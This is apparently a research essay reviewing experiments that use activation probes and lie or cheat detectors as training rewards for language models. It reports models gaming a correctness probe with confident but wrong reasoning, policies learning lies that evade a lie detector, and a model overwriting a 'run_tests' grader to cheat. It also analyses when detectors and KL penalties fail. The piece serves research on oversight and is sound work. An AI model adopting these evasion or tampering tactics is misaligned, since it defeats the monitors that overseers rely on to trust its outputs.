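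The lowest AUC in the table comes from the run that used no probe during training. The text classifier chose the training pairs, and even new probes reached an AUC of only 0.770 afterward. If this result is real, it is a clear case of representation drift, and it shows that a fall in a probe's AUC is not enough to establish that a model has learned to evade the probe.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that pairs chosen by a probe preserve the representation because the model must use it to tell the preferred reply from the other one. They contrast this with the text classifier, whose judgements don't depend on the model's representations. But the model received only texts in both cases, and the probe's scores affected only which texts were in the pairs. Their explanation therefore works only if the probe picked pairs that differ in ways the model's existing representation captures especially well.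 That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The differences could also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed and warn that the results are noisy. They don't give the sample size behind the AUCs. If they computed the AUCs on the same 100 prompts, the one for the text-classifier run would be based on only 11 toxic replies and have a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between 0.770 and 0.926 could then be chance, though chance would be a less likely explanation for the gap between 0.770 and 0.992.

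The test of indirect pressure was also mild. The untrained model wrote all the replies, and the probe scored them once, on that model's activations. The scores therefore stayed the same even if training later shifted the activations, and the model was never rewarded for a new kind of reply that the probe missed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the probe would keep scoring new replies from the changing model, and its mistakes could build up over successive rounds. Wehner and Fritz also review stress tests in which some activation monitors failed under indirect pressure and others kept working.

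## A good predictor that failed as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) had a probe keep scoring new answers from a changing model, a harder test that Wehner and Fritz did not run. The paper is a student report for a Stanford course, and its main experiments use one very small model and one kind of puzzle. Its advantage is that they used the same probe in several ways and could check every answer exactly.

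### A probe for correct answers

In the puzzle, called Countdown, the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 97, 11 and 46 and the target is 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program, the verifier, gives a correct answer 1 point, a readable but wrong answer 0.1, and anything else 0.

Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, that already imitated worked solutions. Training it for 100 steps with the verifier's score as the reward raised its accuracy from 29 to 55 percent. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fitted a linear probe to its activations at the marker that ends the reasoning, to predict whether the answer would be correct. On 406 problems the model had not trained on, the probe had an AUC of 0.98.

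This figure slightly overstates the probe's performance, because a probe can order many pairs correctly just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Among answers to the same problem, the average AUC was 0.93. The probe may also mostly detect a result already in the text, because the model has probably found an equation and checked it by the end of its reasoning.

The probe also gave no sign of knowledge that the model didn't express. In 490 cases the model wrote a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. A similar probe, fitted to the activations at the start of each answer, gave the correct answers an average score of 0.86 and the wrong ones 0.15. The activations seem to encode whether the answer the model is about to give is right, not whether it has already written a better one.

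### Choosing among answers

The probe worked well as long as nobody trained against it. When the verifier-trained model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the probe picked one, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 67.0 percent. Sampling answers only until one scored at least 0.95 gave 67.5 percent and needed 6.3 answers on average. When the model withheld any answer that scored below 0.98, it answered about a third of the time and was right in 99.2 percent of those cases.

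Yeung and Ramaswamy also fitted a probe to the version of the model that only imitated solutions, and it still worked on the verifier-trained version. Its AUC there was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for a probe fitted to that version. A hundred steps of ordinary reinforcement learning had therefore caused little representation drift, at least in the direction the probe reads. With a model three times as large, the AUC was 0.97 and choosing among 16 answers added 8.6 points.

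### The same probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the verifier's score with the probe's. They did two training runs of 100 steps each, one starting from the verifier-trained model and the other from the imitation model. They still logged the verifier's scores but didn't use them in training.

| Step | Probe's score, from verifier-trained model | Verifier's result | Probe's score, from imitation model | Verifier's result |
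| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the run from the verifier-trained model, accuracy held up for about 20 steps, fell slightly by step 30, and fell steeply after step 40. A developer who stopped after 20 steps would have seen no problem, but also almost no improvement. The run from the imitation model went wrong immediately. The probe had not been fitted to that model, and at step 0 its average score was already 17 points above the true accuracy. Its ranking was probably still good at that point, since probes transferred between the two versions with an AUC of at least 0.95.

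The report's headline losses of 25 points for the first run and 22 for the second come from different measurements. The first figure is from the training log, and the second is from a separate test of the model's first answer to each problem. On that test, accuracy fell 31 points in the first run, from 55.0 to 23.6 percent, and 22 points in the second, from 29.0 to 7.3 percent. At the end of the second run, 93 percent of the answers were wrong, but the average score was 0.99, which had earlier indicated an almost certainly correct answer.

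The KL penalty barely constrained the policy. Its weight was 0.001, so the KL distance of 0.37 logged at the end of the first run would reduce the reward by about 0.0004, while the probe's score had risen by 0.54.

A high AUC before training therefore did not prevent the predictor from failing as a reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) similarly found, using a model eight times as large and ten runs per condition, that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

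A weak predictor can also work as a reward. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write exercises that another model would sometimes solve and sometimes fail. Their probes classified 59 to 66 percent of cases correctly, where guessing gives 50. Yet using one of these probes to reward the writer doubled the share of useful coding exercises from 10 to 20 percent, which they confirmed by having the other model attempt them. Their set-up differed in several ways that could explain the success. The probe read a fixed copy of the model, invalid exercises got a penalty whatever the probe's score, and the KL penalty was 50 to 100 times as heavy. The exercises did become less varied. After training, 74 percent of them were about sorting, whereas the most common topic before training made up 32 percent.

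### What the policy learned to write

After the run that started from the imitation model, the policy's reasoning sounded careful, but its arithmetic was wrong. It typically opened with "Let me analyze this step by step", followed by numbered steps. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase in the reasoning, such as "therefore", numbered steps and claims to have verified something. In the verifier-trained model, 15 percent of answers had at least three kinds, and answers with more kinds were more likely to be correct (a correlation of 0.32). After training on the probe, every answer had at least three kinds, and the correlation fell to 0.03. Their explanation is that the probe had learned to associate this style with correct answers, and the policy learned to produce the style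 without the mathematics.

This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They could have added the phrases to wrong solutions and checked whether the scores rose. They could also have fitted a probe to solutions rewritten in neutral prose, which they suggest as future work. They also used the verifier-trained model for comparison, although this run began from the imitation model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the style was new.

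The report's second claim is harder to believe: that the two policies learned opposite ways to exploit the probe, the first by rambling through many answers and the second by giving only one. Extra answers could not have raised the reward, because the probe took its reading before the first answer, and a language model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. An appendix to the report traces the rambling to a mismatch in how the test software recognised the end of a text.

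### What "gradient access" meant

Training in the failed runs left out the encoding term, as reinforcement learning normally does, so the pressure was indirect, although the report describes these runs as giving the policy full "gradient access" to the probe. The experiment is therefore evidence that indirect pressure can ruin a readout reward, but it provides no evidence about direct pressure.

The probe read its activations from a reference model that Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round. The report calls this model "frozen", but only in the sense that no gradient entered it. The activations the probe read therefore changed with the policy, even though the probe's own weights stayed the same.

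The score could therefore have risen because the policy wrote different reasoning, encoded the same reasoning differently, or both. The stock phrases suggest that changes in the text contributed. Yeung and Ramaswamy could have measured the encoding's contribution by running the final policy's answers through the original model and comparing the scores, but they report no such test.

### A steering test with 97 examples

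They did use steering to look for a change inside the model. For 97 pieces of finished reasoning, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the marker where the probe is applied, then let the model write its answer. For comparison, they repeated this with random directions of the same size. They ran the whole test on the verifier-trained model before and after training it on the probe's score.

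| Strength of the push | Before: probe's direction | Before: random | After: probe's direction | After: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before training on the probe, pushing the model's internal representation along the probe's direction raised accuracy no more than pushing it in a random direction. After training, at strength 1, the probe's direction gave an accuracy 8.3 points higher than a random direction did. A control direction that also predicted correctness, but that training had not rewarded, gave an accuracy 1.5 points lower than a random direction did. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it.

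The sample is too small to support this. With 97 examples in each group, the difference between two accuracies near 58 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. For the lower accuracies after training it is about 6, so 8.3 points is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and it is the largest of three results. The gap between the probe's direction and the control is 9.8 points, with a standard error of 8.5. (These figures treat the groups as independent. They shared the same pieces of reasoning, so the true errors may be smaller, but the report doesn't give the results needed to work that out.)

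The 8.3-point difference meets the report's standard because it lies outside the "null band" of −7 to +2 points, but that band is just the range of the three pre-training differences in the left half of the table. Most of the 8.3 points also come from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7 to 17.0 percent. Pushing along the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over no push, and doubling the strength reversed the advantage. The test does not show whether training gave the direction any control over the answers.

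### Multiplying the probe by a verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three safer ways to use the probe in training. The first multiplies the two scores:

reward = verifier's score × probe's score

A wrong answer now gets a reward of at most 0.1, even with a perfect probe score. A correct answer that the probe scores at 0.6 gets 0.6. The exploit from the failed runs therefore no longer gets more reward than a correct answer, unless the probe scores the correct answer below 0.1. The probe can still influence which correct answers the model tends to give, so training may push the model towards the style the probe scores highest.

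They trained the imitation model on this reward for 100 steps, and accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy on the first answer reached 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for training on the verifier alone. That gain is uncertain, because with one answer per problem, a gain this large would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. It looks highly significant if all 8,000 test answers are counted as independent, but these were 16 answers to each of 500 problems.

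Their second design used the probe to choose which answers the model learned from. The model wrote eight answers, they discarded the four with the lowest probe scores, and the verifier supplied the reward for the rest. This too avoided a collapse and gave a small, uncertain gain of 1.5 points. The average number of answers per test attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which they cite as evidence that the model learned to commit early to a correct answer. But an average of 0.91 means at least 9 percent of attempts contained no answer.

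Rewarding other qualities only when the answer is correct can also be done without probes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends it after a run in which the sum of separate rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

If a verifier already identifies correct answers, a probe for correctness adds little. Multiplying their scores makes more sense when the probe measures something the verifier can't. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a probe to detect reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. An answer kept its verifier reward only if the probe's score was below a threshold. On programming problems, a separate language model that did not see the probe's scores judged 73 percent of answers free of such padding, up from 49 percent. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 83.0 percent on school mathematics but fell from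 21.4 to 18.3 percent on the programming problems, a difference of four problems out of 131.

None of this helps with the SmartVault, whose owner wants the AI's internal knowledge precisely because nobody has a verifier for the diamond.

### The probe as a baseline

The third design keeps the verifier's score as the reward for every answer and uses the probe only to reduce noise. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from each reward, so that an answer becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. Yeung and Ramaswamy's algorithm normally uses the average reward of the model's other answers to the same problem as the baseline. They would replace that average with the probe's average score for those other answers.

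Even a poor baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Suppose a model has one weight, which sets its chance of answering correctly, currently 50 percent. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The update is (reward − baseline) × 0.5 after a correct answer and (reward − baseline) × −0.5 after a wrong one.

| Baseline | Update after a correct answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average |
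| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

The best baseline here is 0.5, the expected reward, because every answer then gives the same update. A baseline of 10 makes training very noisy but doesn't favour wrong answers, so the policy gains nothing by fooling the probe.

This holds only if the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it is subtracted from. If the probe scored that answer, the model would in effect train on the verifier's score minus the probe's. With a perfect probe, the two would cancel and the model would learn nothing.

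Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but never ran it, so their claim that it is stable rests on the mathematics. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested a similar design on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Their probe predicts the policy's average reward on a problem from its activations, and they keep refitting the probe as the policy changes. The model writes two answers to each problem, and each answer's baseline comes from the activations of the other. Training this way raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 25.8 to 50.1. When they took the baseline from the same answer, the score reached only 40.7, which suggests that the condition matters in practice.

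A baseline can make learning steadier, but it adds no information about correctness beyond what the reward provides. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe might not even make learning much steadier, because the better it predicts the verifier, the closer its average comes to the average reward that the algorithm already uses.

They conclude from their experiments that, in general, the less gradient signal a probe supplies, the better the outcome. But both failed runs also removed the verifier from the reward, and every design they call safe keeps it. Their results fit equally well with the simpler rule that training went well when the verifier remained in the reward. To tell the two rules apart, someone would have to train without a verifier while limiting the probe's influence, for example with a much heavier KL penalty.

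A baseline's protection also ends once its estimate replaces the reward. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) proposes replacing the verifier's final score, for some problems, with a learned estimate of how well an answer is going. Errors in the estimate can then change which answers training favours, as the probe's errors did in Countdown.

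## Training with detectors of lies, flattery and cheating

In Countdown, the probe's score and the main reward were both measures of whether an answer was correct. Developers may also want a detector when the main reward favours conduct they are trying to prevent. For example, human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, and a program can pass a test by tampering with it. A developer can penalise the model whenever a readout detects flattery or cheating, but behaving honestly then means giving up some of the main reward.

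### When honesty earns more than lying

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, give the example of an AI in an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks it whether anything unusual has happened. Suppose an honest answer earns a reward T and a lie that nobody notices earns T + G, because the rater likes good news. A detector catches a share d of lies and wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, and each alarm costs the model P. On average,

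honest answer: T − f·P

lie: T + G − d·P

so honesty earns more when

(d − f) · P > G

Suppose the detector catches 60 percent of lies and flags 10 percent of honest answers, and the penalty is 3. The average penalty is then 1.5 higher for a lie than for an honest answer. With this same detector, honesty earns more overall if a lie gains 1 before the penalty, but lying earns more if it gains 2.

A larger penalty can make up for a mediocre detector, as long as the detector is more likely to flag a lie than an honest answer. It also further reduces the reward for honest answers that resemble lies. In the formula d is constant, but training can lower it by changing which lies the model tells.

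### A penalty for flattery

An early test of such a penalty concerned sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a linear probe to the activations of a reward model as it read sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They then replaced the reward R with

R − λ·S

where S is the probe's raw score. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as R did among answers to the same request.

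Papadatos and Freedman asked OpenChat-3.5 for feedback on 300 poems, choosing the feedback by best-of-n sampling with n up to 32. Each prompt said that the user liked the poem, said that the user disliked it, or gave no opinion. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each stated opinion made the feedback more positive than it was without one. The gap between the two rates measures sycophancy, since a model unaffected by the user's opinion would have a gap near zero. As n increased, the gap grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty.

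This was a mild test, because best-of-n sampling changes no weights and picking the best of 32 answers is light optimization compared with a typical training run. A model that praises every poem regardless of the user's opinion has no gap, so the measure also misses that kind of flattery.

### Where the lie detector enters

Cundy and Gleave trained a model using a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicts the background. They imagine a developer with cheap raters, who prefer the lie if they don't notice that it is one, and expensive raters, who recognise lies and reject them.

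They used 5 percent of the data to fit a probe to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of each answer. It had an AUC of 0.993, and they could move its threshold to catch more or fewer lies. The detector then checks the rest of the data and sends every answer it flags to an expensive rater. A missed lie is worth 2, the truth 1, and a caught lie −1. Simulated raters use these values to choose between the two answers to each question, and they prefer a missed lie to the truth 73 percent of the time. (For a caught lie, the paper gives about 5 percent, but its formula gives 12.)

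The scheme can save a developer money when lies are rare. Suppose 10 percent of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector fitted with only 300 examples of lies catches 80 percent of lies and flags 5 percent of honest answers. Fitting the detector and checking the answers it flags would take 18,000 expensive checks, and the average reward for a lie would be −0.4. The same number of random checks would catch only 15 percent of lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55, which is more than the truth earns.

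Cundy and Gleave did not use the detector after labelling the pairs. They trained some policies on the labelled pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). For others, they trained a reward model on the pairs and used its scores in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Either way, the detector reads only the original Llama's activations, so a policy can't evade it by changing its own activations. The policy can still learn to write lies of the kind the detector missed.

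| Training | Share of lies the detector caught in the data | Share of the trained policy's answers that were lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Each row describes one policy, tested on 100 questions. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human judgements 91 percent of the time, so some of the 8 percent in the first row may be GPT-4o's mistakes.

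GRPO policies switched abruptly from honesty to lying as the detection rate fell below a threshold. The paper gives different values for this threshold, between 60 and 75 percent. Below it, the policies lied in more than 85 percent of answers and nearly always evaded the detector used in their training. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

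### Why catching a third of lies was not enough

In this experiment, a missed lie earns 1 more than an honest answer, and getting caught lowers the lie's reward by 3. The expensive raters clear any honest answer the detector flags, so f is effectively zero, and honesty should earn more than lying once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But the policy trained with a detector that caught 57 percent of lies still lied almost all the time, even though the average lie in the data earned only 0.29, less than an honest answer.

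The average is misleading because a policy can specialise in lies that the detector misses. The detector's scores depended partly on wording, and Cundy and Gleave wrote a lie by hand that scored 0.07, while ordinary lies scored above 0.999. A policy that tells only lies like this one gets a reward close to 2 per answer, however many other lies the detector catches.

The policy can learn this only if the reward model can predict which lies the detector will miss. If q is the chance that the detector misses a particular lie, the lie earns 2q − (1 − q) on average, which exceeds 1 only when q is above two-thirds. When the detector misses few lies, a lie's wording must be strong evidence of a miss for the reward model to score it above 1. Bayes' rule gives how many times more common that wording must be among missed lies than among caught ones.

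| Detection rate | Average reward for a lie | Ratio needed for a lie to beat the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | 0.29 | 2.7 |
| 70% | −0.10 | 4.7 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 8 |
| 95% | −0.85 | 38 |

A good detector also leaves fewer missed lies for the reward model to learn from. Cundy and Gleave trained a second kind of reward model with direct information about whether the detector had caught each lie. At a detection rate of 88 percent, this reward model recognised about 35 percent of the missed lies, and the policy lied in about a quarter of its answers. At 70 percent, the reward model recognised 55 percent of them, and the policy lied in about 90 percent of its answers. They doubt that better recognition alone can explain such a large increase in lying.

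Policies trained with this better-informed reward model also needed a higher detection rate before they became honest, about 75 percent instead of 60. Honesty therefore depended partly on the reward model not learning the detector's blind spots. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn these blind spots from fewer examples. But lies may also be easier to detect in larger models, since the AUC rose from 0.981 with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 with 70 billion. Policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

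False alarms can also cause problems. In a variant that avoids about 48,600 expensive checks, the detector's result is final, so an honest answer that is flagged gets −1. Up to a detection rate of 90 percent, results were similar to the original scheme's. Above that, lying became more common again, mainly because of one policy. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector.

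### Exploration and the KL penalty

GRPO finds the detector's blind spots more easily than DPO because it explores. The policy writes eight answers to each question and learns which ones the reward model scores higher. DPO trains the policy only on fixed pairs, with one lie per question, so the policy can't easily learn what distinguishes the lies that raters preferred.

At a detection rate of 82 percent, a policy that lied as often as the raters preferred lies would lie in roughly a fifth of its answers. The DPO policy lied in 15 percent, which is close. It seems to have learned how often raters preferred lies overall without learning which lies the detector misses. But the original Llama already lied in 22 percent of its answers, so the low rate is better evidence that DPO failed to learn evasion than that training with the detector made the model honest.

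A KL penalty can prevent evasion if the reference model rarely writes evasive lies. Suppose it writes one for every 10,000 honest answers. Under a penalty with weight β, such lies become as common as honest answers only if they earn at least β × ln(10,000), or 9.2β, more than the truth. For β = 0.1, the value Cundy and Gleave normally used, this is 0.92, nearly the whole gain from a missed lie. For β = 0.01 it is only 0.09. (The reward model's scores may be on a different scale, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

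With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, policies trained with a penalty strength β below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90 percent of the time. Lying fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught 91 percent, β mattered much less. Very low values of β also made the answers repetitive, and at β = 0.001 every answer followed the same vague template. Developers of reasoning models now tend to use low values of β, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether a value high enough to prevent lying would be practical in the largest training runs.

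### A grader that the model could overwrite

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a forum post by Aria Wong, tests a probe penalty against cheating on programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for code that passed the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The grader ran the tests by calling a function named "run_tests", which the model could replace by writing its own function with that name. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it learned to replace the function within about 100 steps, and afterwards it cheated on 79 percent of new problems.

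Wong then subtracted 3 points whenever a probe flagged an answer. The probe was accurate on only 80 percent of answers during training, but the model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs. No run contained more than three cheating answers out of about 51,000. For comparison, Wong simulated a monitor by taking the correct verdicts and reversing a random 10 percent of them. With the same penalty, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs.

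*Steering RL Training* therefore concludes that the probe outperformed a more accurate monitor. But almost every answer in the probe's runs was honest, so its 80 percent accuracy means it flagged about a fifth of honest answers. That figure barely depends on d, the share of cheating the probe would catch. On separate data the probe had an AUC of 0.99, so it may well have caught more cheating than the simulated monitor.

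Three runs are also too few to establish that the penalty is reliable. A method that failed half the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in eight. When Wong discarded the flagged answers without penalising them, one of three runs with the probe learned to cheat. Across the various monitors, a minority of runs learned to cheat, and in those runs the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. This suggests that the model was learning to evade the monitor, though the post calls the evidence inconclusive.

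Wong and colleagues later ran each condition ten times, for twice as many steps, and the probe penalty failed in most runs. They had fitted this probe to other kinds of data because developers often won't know in advance how a model will cheat. A probe fitted to examples of this particular cheat, taken from three earlier runs, did suppress cheating. The probe in the 2025 experiment was also fitted to such examples, which probably explains much of its success. But a developer who has these examples already knows about the loophole and could close it.

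### The same detector on different problems

The payoff condition also shows why one detector can succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones. If the model has a chance s of solving a programming problem honestly, an undetected cheat gains 3 × (1 − s) on average. The penalty is 3, so honesty earns more when

d − f > 1 − s

The simulated monitor catches 90 percent of cheating and flags 10 percent of honest answers.

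| Chance of solving the problem | Average reward for an honest attempt | Average reward for cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 0.80 |

The figures in the third row are from Wong and colleagues and are for a typical solution rate when cheating breaks out. Even then, some problems are much harder than average. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so if no honest attempt succeeds, an average of 0.8 is enough to make cheating more common. The 2025 post describes one run that failed this way.

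Easier problems did reduce cheating, with and without a monitor. Without one, all the runs learned to cheat when the model could initially solve 20 percent of the training problems, but 60 percent did when it could solve 49 percent. The formula can't fully explain this, because without a monitor a successful cheat always earns at least as much as an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers also delay cheating because training can reinforce those answers instead.

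The formula predicts some of the effects of changing the penalty. With a light penalty or a detector that rarely fired, the model learned to cheat without first learning to evade the detector, because cheating still earned a high reward. A heavy penalty suppressed cheating better, but in the harshest setting, which doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers that the probe scored as harmless.

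The detection rate also varies between tasks. Wong and colleagues trained a model to answer patients' questions with a reward that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Simply penalising answers that a probe flagged did not reduce this flattery. They then made the probe more sensitive, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Together, these changes reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward.

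The same changes helped only slightly when the model wrote biographies and was rewarded for including many facts. The probe had detected 68 percent of the invented facts in its own training data, but only about 30 percent of the false biographies the model wrote as it learned to exploit the reward.

Some of these differences may depend on how clearly the misconduct shows in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. Removing the passages that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. A model that cheats by replacing the grader has to write the replacement in its visible output. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small model learned to exploit a bug in an arithmetic checker. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did simple checks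 such as searching the output for particular strings. A lie about something the user can't check may leave no such trace in the answer, so a probe's success against visible cheating is weak evidence that it would detect such a lie.

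## Reading from a model that is not being trained

In Countdown, training changed both the policy's answers and the activations that the probe read. A developer can prevent training from directly changing the activations by using a frozen reader, a copy of the model whose weights stay fixed while another copy is trained. The policy writes an answer, the frozen reader processes it, and a probe on the reader's activations produces the reward.

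### What freezing prevents

Write R₀(y) for the score that the frozen reader gives to a text y. The policy's weights θ don't affect this score, so the gradient of the average reward is

∇J = E[R₀(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)]

The encoding term is now actually zero, not just ignored, and drift in the policy's activations can't change the reward. A false statement that scored 0.27 before training will score 0.27 throughout training, and the policy can increase its reward only by writing something else.

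The policy may write something else that is also false. A probe on a frozen reader is a fixed function from texts to numbers, like an ordinary reward model. A policy can therefore still overoptimize it, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, or learn to evade it, as Cundy and Gleave's policies did.

Freezing also means that the reward depends on what the frozen model represents, rather than what the policy being trained represents. Suppose that during training, the policy that runs the SmartVault discovers a trick for fooling the camera that the frozen model hasn't learned. The frozen model may then represent the diamond as safe when it is gone.

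### Four probes for false claims

Prasad and colleagues used a frozen reader to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model, to make fewer false factual claims, which researchers call hallucinations. Before this training, they had the model write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Each answer contained about 65 checkable claims. Gemini checked nearly five million claims twice each and found 23 percent unsupported.

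The untrained Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded its corrections and retractions. Only 15 percent of the corrections replaced the error with something true. Retractions succeeded more often, 69 percent of the time, because they only have to withdraw the right claim.

From these labels the researchers fitted four probes to the untrained model's activations:

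- The localization probe marks which words belong to a claim.
- The classification probe estimates whether the claim is false.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the actual error.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.

These probes are more complex than linear probes. The localization probe is a small transformer, and the others learn how much weight to give each token.

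During training, the policy answers a question and the frozen Gemma reads the answer. Wherever the classification probe gives a claim a score of at least 0.7, the policy writes 32 attempts to deal with it, and the retraction or correction probe scores them. The frozen Gemma also supplies the ratings of legibility and relevance, by answering yes-or-no questions about the text. For a correction, the rules for combining these ratings with the probe's score are:

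| Attempted correction | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, or refers to the fact-checking set-up | 0 |
| Doesn't actually correct anything | 0 |
| Less specific than the claim it replaces | Probe's score, at most 0.65 |
| As specific as the claim it replaces | Probe's score, between 0.1 and 0.95 |

Retractions earn about 0.62 at most. They also pay a charge, λ, which changes after each batch:

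new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

Retracting earns less reward if the policy does it too often. This penalty turned out to be necessary. In the first 60 steps, the share of flagged false claims that the policy properly retracted rose from 13 to 50 percent, while the share it properly corrected fell from 4 to 3 percent. By the end of training, it properly retracted 36 percent and properly corrected 17 percent.

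The run lasted 360 steps and scored 32,768 attempts per step, or 11.8 million in total. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the same number of Gemini checks would have cost at least $344,064 in web searches alone.

### Where the 58 percent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58 percent fewer hallucinations when the trained model is used together with the probes. While the model writes a test answer, the localization and classification probes check it for false claims. When they flag one, the model writes 32 attempts to deal with it, the other two probes help choose the best, and the chosen text goes into the answer before the model continues.

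The fall can be reconstructed from the average counts of false claims per answer.

| | False claims written | Net number repaired | False claims left | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Untrained, with monitor, one attempt | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model | 15.8 | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained, with monitor, one attempt | 9.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 57% |
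| Trained, with monitor, best of 32 attempts | 9.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 58% |

The trained model alone accounts for 10 of the 58 points, even though training rewarded it only for dealing with flagged claims, never for making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 points come from placing corrections in the answer, after which the model writes fewer false claims. The repairs themselves contribute the remaining 13.

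The untrained model achieves more than half of this fall with the same monitor. Its repairs are poor, but having them in the text still cuts new false claims by about a quarter. Prasad and colleagues suggest that corrections stop the model from building on its earlier errors and may also make it more careful. When both models get one attempt per claim, training increases the total fall from 31 to 57 percent. Of the roughly 25 extra points, about 10 come from the model's own answers, 9 from a stronger effect of the inserted text, and 6 from better repairs.

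The trained model made as many claims per answer as the untrained one without the monitor, and 59 instead of 64 with it, so the result didn't come from saying much less. Gemini rated the trained model's unmonitored answers better in 508 of 999 comparisons. Fine-tuning instead on the examples used to fit the correction and retraction probes worked less well. It reduced hallucinations by 39 percent with the monitor and not at all without it.

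Training had one clear bad effect, which was to make the model abandon true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. There is about one such claim per answer. The untrained model kept 37 percent of them, while the trained model kept almost none and corrected or retracted the rest. The published reward rules give no positive reward for keeping a flagged claim, so the policy could learn this behavior without fooling the probe. Prasad and colleagues subtract the damaged true claims from the number of repaired claims, so the 58 percent already accounts for this damage.

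Wrong repairs can also spoil an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model retracted its claim to know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said. Something similar happened in about 3 percent of answers.

### Whether the probes still worked

After training, the researchers checked whether the reward probes also worked on the policy's own activations. They used the probes to help select the best of 32 attempts, once from the policy's activations and once from the frozen Gemma's. The model dealt properly with 55 percent of flagged false claims in both cases. The paper's text describes this as a test on a single seed, but its full results list three seeds, with closely matching results.

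This transfer test is weaker than it looks, because selection hardly mattered by then.

| Share of flagged false claims dealt with properly | One attempt | Best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 17% | 31% |
| Trained model | 52% | 55% |

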